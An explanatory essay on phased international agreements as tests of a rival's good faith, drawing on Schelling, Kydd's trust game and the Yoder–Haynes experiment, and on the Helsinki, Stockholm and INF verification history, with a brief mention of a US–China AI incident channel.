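# Phased International AI Agreements: Using Early Steps to Test Good Faith

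## What a good-faith test is

A phased agreement is an agreement whose obligations fall due in phases, with later phases depending on earlier ones. Rival states have made such agreements in arms control, ceasefires and trade. Phases are often separated by a gate, which is a stated condition the parties must meet before the next phase begins, such as completing an inspection or releasing a number of prisoners. A good-faith test is an early phase that a state treats as evidence of the other side's good faith, meaning its intention to keep the agreement even when cheating would benefit it in the short run. The state asks for something small and sees whether the other side delivers it before deciding whether to risk something large.

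The question now matters for AI because China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that by November the two governments were beginning talks on the risks of advanced models. Each government may come to see the other's use of the channel as a sign of how it would behave under a larger agreement.

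### Good faith in treaty law

"Good faith" means something different in treaty law. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) requires parties to perform every treaty in force in good faith (Article 26) and to interpret treaties in good faith (Article 31). Kolb (2006), a study of good faith in international law, distinguishes three legal meanings of the term: a state of mind, a legal standard, and a general principle that protects, among other things, the legitimate expectations a state has raised in others. The International Court of Justice relied on the general principle in 1974, when it held that a state can bind itself by a unilateral declaration. In 1988 the court added that good faith does not create an obligation where none would otherwise exist.

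The legal duty of good faith falls equally on every party. A state that runs a good-faith test wants to know what the other side will do later, when more is at stake, which a court need not decide. A government could carry out the first phase fully and then use a lawful withdrawal clause to leave just before the second. It would have breached nothing, but its rival would still have misjudged it. Governments that mean to comply also sometimes miss deadlines because their ministries are slow. Of Kolb's three concepts, the state of mind comes closest to what a rival is trying to find out.

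### Why rivals divide their agreements

A government can often count another's missiles, but it cannot observe what the other intends to do with them. So two states that would both prefer to cooperate may still arm against each other, because each fears the other would take advantage of its restraint. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Disarming first is risky because a state that disarms alone ends up worse off than if neither had disarmed.

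In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling gives the classic argument for splitting a bargain into steps. He imagines two parties who each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other pays too. Each is tempted to keep its money once the other has paid, and each knows this, so they may never agree. If they divide the sum into small consecutive contributions, "each can try the other's good faith for a small price." With a hundred equal instalments, neither party has more than $10,000 at risk at a time.

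In this example, a party that cheats on the third instalment loses the benefit of the remaining ninety-seven, so even a party with no scruples has an incentive to keep paying and may do so. The other side may also learn something from each payment about who it is dealing with. The incentive can work perfectly while this information stays poor, since a cheat who pays because cheating is not yet profitable looks exactly like an honest partner. Money also divides evenly, unlike much of what states bargain over. When most of the value is in the last phase, each side has to use the other's good behaviour in the earlier phases to predict whether it will comply in the last.

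### Types of state and costly signals

Theorists simplify the problem by sorting states into two types. A trustworthy state would rather cooperate with a cooperating partner than cheat it, while an exploitative state would rather cheat. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) calls these types benign and hostile. Both types fare worst when they cooperate and the other side cheats. Each state knows its own type but can only estimate the other's. Prior trust is the probability a state assigns, before the first step, to the other being trustworthy.

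The labels describe a state's preferences in one relationship and do not determine how it will act. A trustworthy state that starts with little trust in the other side may refuse to cooperate out of fear, so a refusal is weaker evidence of bad intentions than it looks.

Promises do little to distinguish trustworthy states from exploitative ones, since both can make them just as easily. A costly signal is an act that would harm an exploitative state's interests more than a trustworthy one's. The usual example is cutting an army's offensive forces. A state that plans to expand must abandon or weaken its plans, while a state without such plans loses less. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) shows that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

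The term has a looser meaning in diplomacy. *Costly Signals*, Kemp's commentary on de-escalation between Russia and Ukraine, uses it to mean that a leader who goes first may face accusations of appeasement, and that a side that fails to reciprocate damages its own reputation. Both harms are real, but an accusation of appeasement could hurt a trustworthy leader as much as an exploitative one, and a harm that falls equally on both does not help an observer tell them apart.

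An observer also has to see what happened. Verification means that one side, or a third party, checks whether the other is doing what it agreed to do. It often starts from a declaration, which is a state's formal statement of what it holds or does. Schelling pointed out that parties may have to base a bargain on something observable even when they care about something else, as when an employer pays a salesman by sales because nobody can measure effort. States make the same substitution, and a government can then meet the measured condition while defeating its purpose.

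### Four purposes of an early phase

Negotiators give four reasons for starting small: to test intentions, to build capacity and habits, to reduce accidents, and to buy time. People often confuse these purposes because a single measure can serve more than one, but each has its own standard of success.

A test of intentions works when trustworthy and exploitative states behave differently. It can be worth running even if the other side fails, because the failure comes early and does little harm.

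Early steps meant to build capacity and habits succeed when the parties get better at cooperating. Inspectors learn their work, officials learn whom to call, and each side learns what the other means by its terms. Schelling recommended negotiating minor items for "practice" before a major issue. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. The parties can improve in this way without learning each other's type, but the need for practice affects how a state should interpret a failure, since an early breach may come from inexperience.

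Confidence-building measures are exchanges of information, notice or access meant to reduce fear and misreading without limiting capabilities. Many of them aim mainly to reduce accidents. A crisis hotline can work even between two states that would exploit each other whenever they could, because neither wants a war that starts by mistake. A state's willingness to answer the hotline is therefore weak evidence that it would keep a promise requiring sacrifice.

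An early phase succeeds in buying time when it delays something dangerous, such as the growth of a weapons stockpile, while negotiators work on the rest of the agreement. Whether the delay helps both sides depends on how each uses it. An exploitative state may want a pause so that it can cheat later from a better position.

President Macron of France called for a one-month truce in attacks on air, sea and energy infrastructure in the Russia–Ukraine war. Kemp writes that such a truce would both reduce suffering and determine whether President Putin was interested in real negotiations and acting in good faith. The relief would be worth having whether or not Putin was acting in good faith. But observing the truce would not be enough to show good faith, because a government that wanted only a month to repair and rearm could observe it too.

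### What compliance can reveal

Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Under this rule, after a state has complied, the probability that it is trustworthy equals the share of trustworthy states among all states that would have complied.

Suppose prior trust is 0.40. Then, of 1,000 possible rivals that look the same from outside, 400 are trustworthy and 600 are exploitative. Trustworthy states comply with the first step 95% of the time, with confusion or bad luck accounting for the other 5%, so 380 of them comply. If the step is so easy that exploitative states comply 80% of the time, 480 of them also comply. Trustworthy states then make up 380 of the 860 that comply, so compliance raises trust from 0.40 to only about 0.44. If exploitative states comply 20% of the time, only 120 of them comply, and compliance raises trust to 380 out of 500, or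 0.76.

| How often an exploitative state complies | Trust after compliance | Trust after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.04 |

A step is diagnostic if trustworthy states take it much more often than exploitative ones do. Passing the easy step in the first row is barely diagnostic, but failing it is still quite informative, because so few trustworthy states would fail something that easy.

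Weak verification makes even a well-chosen step less informative. Suppose inspectors catch half of all breaches of the step that exploitative states carry out only 20% of the time. Then 390 trustworthy states and 360 exploitative ones appear to comply, so a clean report raises trust to 0.52 instead of 0.76.

Repeating an easy step probably builds less trust than the arithmetic alone implies. Nine easy steps in a row would bring trust to about 0.76 if each were an independent test, but they are unlikely to be independent. A state that complied the first time because it was waiting for a bigger prize has the same reason to comply every time after that.

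### The cheaper the step, the easier for a cheat

The percentages in the example would change with how much the step demands of a state and how large the reward is in the next phase. A state that plans to cheat is more willing to take a step that demands little, and more willing still if the next phase offers a large reward. Yet states that distrust each other find a first step acceptable because it demands little.

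Making a step riskier creates another problem. Suppose a step is so risky that only 30% of trustworthy states take it, along with 5% of exploitative ones. Compliance would raise trust to 0.80, but 70% of trustworthy states would refuse, and their rivals would trust them less than before. Yoder and Haynes describe this as the "Goldilocks problem" put forward by offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about one another. On that view, a cooperative step is either too dangerous for a well-meaning state or so safe that an ill-meaning one will take it to hide its plans. Kydd reaches a more hopeful conclusion with a formal model, in which some steps are safe enough for well-meaning states but too risky for most ill-meaning ones.

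### Osgood's proposal

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, developed an early version of the idea of building trust by graded steps. He noticed that each hostile move in the Cold War drew a matching one from the other side, and reasoned that peaceful moves might do the same. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reported two of his examples: withdrawing from some foreign bases, and making the American early warning system work in both directions, to show that the United States did not intend to strike first.

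Osgood set out the full scheme in a 1962 book and called it GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. An article in the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) reproduces six of its rules. A state should announce each initiative publicly beforehand, present it as part of a deliberate policy and invite the other side to reciprocate. The initiatives should be sincere, varied in kind and place, and unpredictable until the announcement. The risk in each initiative should depend on how far the opponent has reciprocated, which works like an informal gate. But the state should also keep taking initiatives for a considerable time even without an immediate response, which a strict gate would forbid.

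The best-known case began in 1963, when President Kennedy announced a halt to American nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Five days later, according to the Clinton St. Quarterly, Premier Khrushchev ordered an end to the production of strategic bombers. Within ten days of the speech, negotiators had agreed on a hotline. Bidgood, a specialist in nonproliferation, counts this as a use of GRIT, but the link to Osgood is weak. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said he had not heard of GRIT until many years later, and that Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech. Neither government gave up anything that would close off its later options, and by autumn the exchange had begun to stall. The episode is decent evidence that a conciliatory move can draw a conciliatory reply, but much weaker evidence about either side's intentions.

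Osgood returned to the scheme in 1980 with a list of ten criteria. Bidgood notes that they put much more weight on protecting the state that moves first in case the other defects. That protection limits the loss from a failed test, but it does not answer an objection that Bidgood takes from the scholar Nicholas Wheeler. Nothing in GRIT itself ensures that a state which reciprocates small steps will prove trustworthy on other issues with higher stakes and a greater temptation to cheat.

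## How big the first step should be: a model and a laboratory experiment

The political scientist Andrew Kydd used a game to address the Goldilocks problem, first in a 2000 article and then in a 2005 book. Yoder and Haynes later ran an experiment in which students played the game for money. In theory, a suitable first step always exists. But when trust is low, the step has to be almost exactly the right size, and the students often failed to cooperate even when it was about right.

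### Kydd's two-round game

Two players, representing two states, play two rounds. In each round they simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect (withhold cooperation). Each player knows its own type but knows only the level of prior trust, *t*, about the other. After the first round, each player sees what the other did, revises its estimate of the other, and chooses again. The game ends after the second round, so neither player has to consider how its second choice will affect later play.

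Yoder and Haynes used these second-round payoffs, in dollars:

| What happens | Trustworthy player gets | Exploitative player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| It defects, the other cooperates | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Both defect | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| It cooperates, the other defects | 0 | 0 |

An exploitative player earns more by defecting whatever its partner does, so it always defects in the second round. A trustworthy player wants to match its partner. It gains 33 cents by cooperating with a cooperator and loses 33 cents by cooperating with a defector, so in a single round it cooperates only if it thinks its partner is at least 50% likely to cooperate.

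The first-round payoffs are the second-round payoffs multiplied by the stakes ratio, alpha (α). At α = 0.2 the first-round stakes are a fifth of the second-round stakes, and at α = 2 they are twice as large.

### What the players should do

If prior trust is high and the first round matters little, both trustworthy and exploitative players cooperate in that round. Exploitative players wait because they can gain more by cheating in the second. Trustworthy players learn nothing from the first round, but they still cooperate in the second because they trusted enough from the start.

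When prior trust is below one half and first-round stakes are low, exploitative players pretend to be trustworthy some of the time, and trustworthy players reward cooperation some of the time. If every exploitative player pretended, first-round cooperation would carry no information, so trustworthy players would refuse to cooperate in the second round and the pretenders would gain nothing. If none of them pretended, first-round cooperation would prove good faith, and an exploitative player would gain a lot by pretending.

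At somewhat higher stakes, only trustworthy players cooperate in the first round. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium, because each player's first move reveals whether they are trustworthy. Two trustworthy players therefore cooperate again in the second round.

If trust is low and the first-round stakes are higher still, everyone defects in both rounds. A trustworthy player would like to cooperate, but the risk of being the only one to do so is too great.

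Universal defection is also possible at every level of stakes and trust, since a player who is sure the other will defect should defect too. Kydd sets this possibility aside as unrealistic, arguing that players who trust each other enough would not settle for the worse outcome. But governments that have been rivals for decades may find it harder to stop expecting each other to defect. The calculation below therefore gives the conditions under which a first step can separate the types, but does not guarantee that it will.

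### Calculating the right size

The limits on alpha follow from the published payoffs if 0.67 and 0.33 are two-thirds and one-third rounded. The assumption is that only trustworthy players cooperate in the first round. If both players cooperate, each concludes that the other is trustworthy. If either defects, both expect defection in the second round.

Take first an exploitative player that is thinking of pretending. Cooperating in the first round costs it α/3 whoever it faces, because defecting always pays a third of a dollar more before scaling. If its partner is trustworthy, which has probability *t*, the pretence lets it cheat in the second round and earn 1 instead of 1/3. Its expected gain from pretending is therefore 2*t*/3. It has no reason to pretend when

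α/3 ≥ 2*t*/3, which simplifies to **α ≥ 2*t***.

A trustworthy player expects the same later gain, 2*t*/3, because mutual cooperation in the second round also pays it 1 instead of 1/3. But the first step costs it less. It gains α/3 by cooperating if its partner is trustworthy and loses α/3 if not, which makes an expected cost of α(1 − 2*t*)/3. It cooperates when

α(1 − 2*t*)/3 ≤ 2*t*/3, which simplifies to **α ≤ 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*)**.

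When prior trust *t* is below one half, the first step separates the two types if alpha lies between 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). When prior trust is one half or higher, there is no upper limit, because a trustworthy player no longer expects to lose anything by cooperating in the first round.

| Prior trust | Smallest first step that works (α) | Largest first step that works (α) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
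| 0.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

These limits match the predictions Yoder and Haynes published for their experiment. With prior trust of one-third, they predict mixed behaviour at stakes ratios up to 0.6, separation at 0.8 and 1, and defection by everyone at 2. A ratio of 2 is exactly the calculated upper limit, where a trustworthy player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

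The range narrows at low trust because the two types lose nearly the same amount by cooperating in the first round. At a prior trust of 0.10, a trustworthy player expects to meet a cheat nine times out of ten, so it is unlikely to gain from that round. Cooperating then loses an exploitative player 0.33α and a trustworthy one 0.27α. A first step will tell them apart only if the loss from it falls in that small gap.

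Negotiators would also need to know the level of trust. A first step worth as much as the second (α = 1) separates the types at any prior trust from 0.25 up to 0.50, so a government could badly misjudge trust and still choose a suitable step. A step with α = 0.22, suitable for prior trust of 0.10, works only if the true level is between about 0.09 and 0.11. No government can measure a rival's trust that finely, or value an inspection against a missile cut to within a few per cent. Kydd's result that a suitable step always exists is correct in this game, but it may have little practical use for bitter rivals.

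### The experiment

Yoder and Haynes ran 18 sessions at Purdue University with 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations. Each session had 24 to 43 games. For every game, the computer paired the players at random and assigned each a type. It also set prior trust at one-third, one-half or two-thirds, and the stakes ratio at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2. Players knew the prior trust, the stakes ratio and their own type, but could not talk to each other. Between the rounds, they saw what their partner had done, guessed the partner's type for a 50-cent prize and stated how confident they were.

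The design favoured cooperation. In 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust, the model predicts that every trustworthy pair will cooperate in the second round. Yoder and Haynes chose these conditions partly because of a pilot in which prior trust was always one-third. Players in the pilot cooperated far less than the model predicts, and reassurance worked best at lower stakes than predicted, so a negotiator who relied on the formula would probably choose too large a first step.

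In the main results, trustworthy pairs cooperated in the second round most often at intermediate stakes, as Kydd's theory predicts. With all trust levels combined, this rate peaked at just over 40% when the stakes ratio was 0.6, and was much lower at ratios of 0.2 and 2.

The first-round moves explain the peak. Trustworthy players cooperated at a steady rate up to a ratio of 0.6 and less often above it. Exploitative players stopped pretending at lower ratios, and their cooperation fell sharply between 0.2 and 0.4. Trustworthy players therefore made under 60% of the cooperative moves at a ratio of 0.2, but nearly 85% at a ratio of 2. If the three trust levels came up about equally often, half of all players were trustworthy, so cooperation at the lowest stakes raised the chance that a player was trustworthy only from 50% to just under 60%. The players seem to have understood this, because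 their stated trust rose more after a cooperative move at higher stakes.

But participants cooperated much less than the model predicts. When prior trust was one-third, 60–80% of trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even at stakes ratios between 0.4 and 1. When it was two-thirds, the model predicts that all trustworthy pairs will succeed, but at most 54% did. Kydd had argued that initial distrust need not prevent reassurance as long as the first step is the right size, but in the laboratory, pairs with less initial trust did worse.

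This caution cost the players money. With prior trust of two-thirds and a stakes ratio of 0.6, a trustworthy player could expect $0.91 from cooperating in the first round and $0.65 from defecting, given how others actually played. Across all conditions where cooperating first was the better choice, trustworthy players still defected 43.4% of the time. At that rate, even though most trustworthy players cooperated, two of them choosing independently would both cooperate only about a third of the time.

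Some of the defectors may have defected because they disliked risk. But they also judged their partners less accurately, guessing their type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated. When a partner cooperated, the defectors' trust rose by an average of 0.19, compared with 0.25 for the cooperators. Yoder and Haynes conclude that assuming the worst is a disposition some people have rather than a rational response to the game.

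### How far students resemble governments

The use of students affects the two main findings differently. Cooperation peaked at intermediate stakes even among undergraduates, so the same pattern should appear among officials if they reason more carefully. The low level of cooperation is less likely to hold for officials, because more careful players might come closer to what the model predicts. Yoder and Haynes cite Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz, who found that students and military officers make different choices. However, that research used realistic stories, and an abstract game with clear payoffs leaves less room for such differences. The students' behaviour also changed little with practice, which makes it less likely that confusion about the rules explains their choices.

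The experiment left out much of what makes diplomacy hard. The students knew the level of prior trust exactly, saw the stakes in dollars and observed each other's moves without error. Governments have to estimate both trust and stakes, can misread each other's moves, and have far more to lose than a dollar or two. But they can also talk to each other and spend months studying a rival before they decide. The experiment is good evidence that people respond to the size of a first step roughly as Kydd described, though its percentages are a poor guide to how often real agreements would succeed.

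### The offensive-realist objection

Offensive realists doubt that a state can learn much about a rival's intentions by any method. Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argues that neither a great power's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide. He explains why in a policy brief based on the article, International Security's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*. Great powers rarely make deep arms cuts, because cuts would leave them vulnerable and could make them look weak. Their weapons don't reveal much either, since a great power needs both offensive and defensive arms, and states have struggled to tell the two apart. An aggressor also has reason to appear peaceful, and a peaceful state may even have reason to appear aggressive to deter attack.

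Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues more narrowly that states can reveal peaceful motives without endangering themselves only when offensive and defensive forces are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. If defence is stronger, every state will buy defensive weapons whatever its motives, so only a large concession will reveal those motives. Buying defensive weapons then corresponds to the low end of Kydd's range, where the step is so safe that every state takes it.

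Kydd's reply starts from a premise that offensive realists share, that all states value their security. Trustworthy and exploitative states therefore lose equally when a rival cheats them. Only exploitative states gain by cheating, so a trustworthy state is always willing to run a slightly larger risk to cooperate, and some step will fall between the two limits. Yoder and Haynes quote the conclusion of his 2005 book, that trustworthy states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with." They accept the logic and think offensive realism may hold only as a description of how some decision-makers behave.

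The reply answers the claim that no informative first step can exist, but not Rosato's further point that intentions change. In Kydd's game, a player's type stays the same for both rounds. A real government might complete the first phase in good faith and then lose power, or change its plans, before the second. Its rival would have judged its intentions correctly in the first phase but wrongly predicted what happened next. This problem grows with the time between phases, and no choice of stakes removes it.

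### When a state can afford to wait

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that earlier models made reassurance look easier than it is, partly because many left out changes in power. A state that expects to grow stronger has reason to cooperate while it is weak, so that it avoids provoking its rivals and can exploit them later from a better position. Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s. It cooperated with US-led institutions, but some American observers pointed out that a hostile China would have done the same to protect its economic rise.

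Under the experiment's payoffs, an exploitative state gains two-thirds by cheating in the second round. If growing power doubled that gain to four-thirds and nothing else changed, the smallest first step that deters pretending would also double, from 2*t* to 4*t*, where *t* is prior trust. The largest step that a trustworthy state will risk would stay at 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). When prior trust is below 0.25, the step needed to deter pretending would be larger than a trustworthy state will risk, so no first step could separate the two types. At prior trust of 0.10, for example, the step would have to be at least 0.40 to deter an exploitative state from pretending, but at most 0.25 for a trustworthy state to accept it.

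This is consistent with Kydd's result, which depends on trustworthy states being more willing to take risks than untrustworthy ones. If the future prize is large enough, that condition fails. Yoder and Haynes noted in 2020 that more elaborate models had found reassurance possible even when power shifts, so the calculation shows a danger but doesn't prove that reassurance is generally impossible. One response would be to keep the second phase small, since a smaller prize gives a cheat less reason to wait for it.

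Yoder also compares reassurance with threats. A leader who publicly threatens to fight over some territory will lose political support by backing down, but a leader who means the threat loses nothing by making it. Promises of restraint seldom work this way, because voters are less inclined to punish a leader for breaking a promise to a rival. Experiments have found that this penalty is weaker for assurances than for threats, or absent. Most other signals of peaceful intent require even an honest state to give something up. An arms control agreement, for instance, has to favour the other side to be convincing, because an exploitative state would gladly sign one that favoured itself.

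Even a step that requires a real sacrifice can be hard to interpret when the observer does not know which issue motivated it. Yoder points out that an exploitative state will try to link its cooperative behaviour to the issues its rival cares about most, and its uncooperative behaviour to minor ones. A government might make a real sacrifice on trade without revealing anything about its military plans. The stakes ratio in Kydd's game is based on the assumption that both rounds test the same preference, so a first step of the right size could still be a poor test if it concerns a different subject from the second.

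### The trade-off in strict reciprocity

Many phased agreements reward each act of compliance and punish each breach. This is a sensible way to get compliance, but it makes compliance weaker evidence of good intentions. Haynes and Yoder explain why in *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* (2024). When a state strictly reciprocates, even a hostile rival has a strong incentive to cooperate, so its cooperation says little about its intentions. Reciprocating less strictly gives a hostile rival less reason to pretend, which makes cooperation better evidence, but the state loses some cooperation it could have had from hostile rivals in the meantime.

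The paper illustrates the trade-off with British foreign policy before the First World War and applies it to relations between the United States and China. The trade-off also affects how a gate should be designed. A gate that opens automatically on compliance and releases a valuable reward is a form of strict reciprocity. Negotiators who mainly want the first phase carried out should use this kind of gate. Those who mainly want to learn whom they are dealing with may prefer a smaller or less certain reward. That would also discourage some honest states from cooperating, so the information gained would have to be worth the cooperation lost.

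### Mistaken readings

In Kydd's game, each player sees exactly what the other did. In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) study games in which players can misread each other's moves. They distinguish misperception (an imperfect view of what the other side did) from misunderstanding (uncertainty about what the other side thinks it saw). The two often occur together. If one state wrongly concludes that its rival has cheated and retaliates, the rival may see only an unprovoked attack and retaliate in turn.

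In a separate one-round model, Kydd found that conflicts between two well-meaning states should be a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that this need not hold when the states meet repeatedly, because a single misperception can start a long spell of conflict. Such conflict can remain fairly common even as misperceptions become very rare. This depends largely on whether both sides can see the same evidence. When each has only its own private reading, neither knows that the other has made a mistake, so neither can correct it. A shared inspection report or a joint body that reviews alleged breaches could therefore help even if it is no more accurate than each side's own intelligence.

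### Domestic policy as a signal

A state can also reveal something about its intentions by what it does at home. Yoder and Haynes give the example of a leader who publicly adopts a peaceful ideology when voters would punish the leader for abandoning it. Domestic reforms may work similarly, as when Mikhail Gorbachev's government freed Soviet dissidents in the 1980s.

In Kydd's game, cooperating in the first round is risky for a trustworthy player only because the other might defect. The benefits of freeing prisoners or loosening censorship depend much less on what a rival does. A government that wants such a reform for its own sake loses little if the rival responds badly, so it can take a large first step even when trust is very low. If an exploitative government would find the reform painful, there is almost no upper limit on the size of that step.

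The weakness of domestic reform as a signal is that a government's domestic and foreign aims may differ. A government can loosen censorship to revive its economy and still intend to cheat on an arms agreement. Rosato rejects all inferences from domestic character. He notes that scholars with access to the archives still disagree about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union sought security or domination, and that a state seeking only security might still plan to eliminate its rivals. Yoder adds that a public commitment to peace can have drawbacks even for a sincere leader, because it also restrains the country in dealing with hostile third parties. Domestic reform is probably most useful when trust is very low, because it can raise trust enough that the size of the first step abroad no longer has to be so exact.

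## European inspections in 1986 and the missile treaty of 1987

In 1975 the Soviet Union agreed to announce its largest military exercises in Europe. In 1986 it agreed to let foreign officers inspect them, and in 1987 it agreed to let Americans count its medium-range missiles and watch their destruction. The ban on those missiles lasted more than three decades. Starting with small steps looks like it succeeded, but it is hard to say how much those steps contributed because the Soviet leadership also changed over those years.

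### Announcing exercises, 1975–1985

The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an agreement among 35 states, dealt mainly with political principles and human rights. A short section on confidence-building called for each state to give 21 days' notice of any manoeuvre involving more than 25,000 troops and encouraged it to invite observers, but gave no state the right to check compliance. According to *CSBMs in the New Europe*, a history by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, NATO regarded these measures as an additional test of the goodwill of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance.

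The Warsaw Pact started announcing its manoeuvres later than NATO did. In November 1975 Britain's defence secretary told Parliament that NATO had announced seven and the Pact none, although he did not know of any that the Pact should have announced (Hansard, 1975). By March 1978 the totals for manoeuvres above 25,000 troops were seven for NATO and six for the Pact (Hansard, 1978).

The US State Department's declassified intelligence paper *CSCE/CBM's* (1977) describes the first Soviet notice of a military exercise. On Sunday 4 January 1976, the Soviet defence ministry called in foreign attachés and gave them exactly 21 days' warning of an exercise by "about 25,000 troops". The analysts wrote that the Soviets had passed the "first test of compliance". They also suspected that the exercise was much smaller than announced, and that Moscow may have announced it to improve its record. The hosts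 were polite to the foreign observers but showed them little of military interest. Giving notice required so little of the Soviet government that it may have looked for chances to do it.

The paper attributes the earlier delay to a dispute inside the Soviet government. Soviet leaders had excluded the military from the last days of the Helsinki negotiations, and the defence ministry then stalled until it reached a compromise with the foreign ministry. A rival that interpreted the Soviet silence in 1975 as a decision to cheat would probably have been wrong.

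The measures failed when they mattered most, in 1981, while a reform movement was challenging Poland's communist government. That spring, four Warsaw Pact armies exercised on Polish territory without notice, and the Pact said that the exercise fell below the threshold. In the autumn Moscow announced another exercise, apparently of about 100,000 troops, but left out the number and gave its location as an area roughly the size of Poland. *East–West Confidence-Building* (Darilek 1998) describes the Soviet exercises near Poland as an obvious attempt to intimidate the reformers. SIPRI judges that Soviet-bloc conduct over the decade was formally correct but contrary to the spirit of the agreement. The evasions of 1981 were much stronger evidence of Soviet intentions than the six earlier notices, consistent with the arithmetic of easy tests.

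### The Stockholm Document

The same 35 states negotiated stronger rules in Stockholm from January 1984 to September 1986.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Size of exercise requiring notice | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Observers | At the host's discretion | Host must invite all states at 17,000 troops |
| Soviet territory covered | Within 250 km of its European borders | Everything west of the Urals |
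| Inspection | None | Up to three a year in each country |

Under the OSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986), a state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection. The host had to reply within 24 hours and admit the team within 36, even if it disputed the reasons for the request. Up to four inspectors then had 48 hours to survey the area from the ground or the air. The host could keep them out of certain military installations, and no country had to accept more than one inspection a year from the same state.

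The rules left one large gap for exercises that commanders called without warning their own troops. The government had to announce such an exercise only when it began, and had to invite observers only if it lasted more than 72 hours. Darilek points out that a state could still use large alerts of this kind to intimidate a neighbour.

The breakthrough on inspection came at the end of August 1986, when Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet general staff, travelled to Stockholm to announce that his government would accept inspectors on its territory (Los Angeles Times, *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks*). His appearance made the promise more believable because the Soviet military had resisted the Helsinki measures and would have to carry out the new ones.

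The rules took effect on 1 January 1987. States carried out only five inspections that year, including one by the United States, according to Joseph Harahan's official history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993). Darilek thought three inspections a year might be too few to prevent a surprise attack, but noted that a refusal to admit inspectors would be a warning.

### How the missile treaty worked

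The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty grew out of a dispute over the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile with three nuclear warheads. The Soviet Union began deploying it in 1977. NATO decided in 1979 to station new American missiles in Western Europe while offering to negotiate. In 1981 President Reagan proposed to cancel the American deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its own missiles of this class, but Soviet leaders refused. The American missiles began to arrive in late 1983. On 8 December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty, agreeing to eliminate all their countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

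The process began with declarations. When the treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988, each government gave the other an updated list of its missiles, launchers and support equipment, with technical specifications, photographs, site diagrams and the coordinates of every site.

| Declared on 1 June 1988 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 846 | 1,846 |
| Launchers | 289 | 825 |
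| All items, including support equipment | 2,332 | 5,439 |
| Sites | 31 | 130 |

Baseline inspections to check these lists ran from 1 July to 29 August. A team of up to ten flew to an agreed airport and only then named the site it wanted to see. The hosts had nine hours to get it there, and the team had up to 24 hours to look around and count. The Americans made 114 inspections covering 129 sites, and the Soviets made 31. Each side also sent a team to measure the other's missiles, so that its inspectors could decide what counted as a missile without relying on the declared dimensions.

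The two governments began destroying missiles before the baseline inspections had finished. American inspectors watched the first Soviet eliminations on 22 July 1988, and the Soviet Union had destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20s by May 1991. The treaty therefore had phases, but it did not make destruction wait until the baseline inspections were complete. The gradual schedule still offered some protection, much as Schelling's instalments did, because either government could have stopped destroying its missiles if it had caught the other cheating.

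Other inspections continued for much longer. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, for as long as 13 years. Each could also make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, and fewer in each of the next ten. The Soviet Union made its first short-notice inspection in September 1988, in West Germany, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets, Adhering to INF Treaty, Make Surprise Tour of U.S. Base* (1988).

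### Discrepancies and disputes

During the baseline period, inspectors from both sides recorded 7,681 items, about 1% fewer than the 7,771 on the two lists. This gap does not prove that anything was missing, because the Votkinsk plant had no baseline inspection and the first eliminations took place the same summer as the inspections.

The missile totals had changed. In 1988 the Los Angeles Times' *‘A Changing Relationship’* reported that 1,752 Soviet and 859 American missiles were to be destroyed, compared with 1,846 and 846 in the June lists. If the newspaper was using figures from the signing, as seems likely, the Soviet total had risen by 94. The Soviet government had reported the increase itself before any inspector arrived. The two countries eventually destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to doc.surf's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, which is the sum of the June figures.

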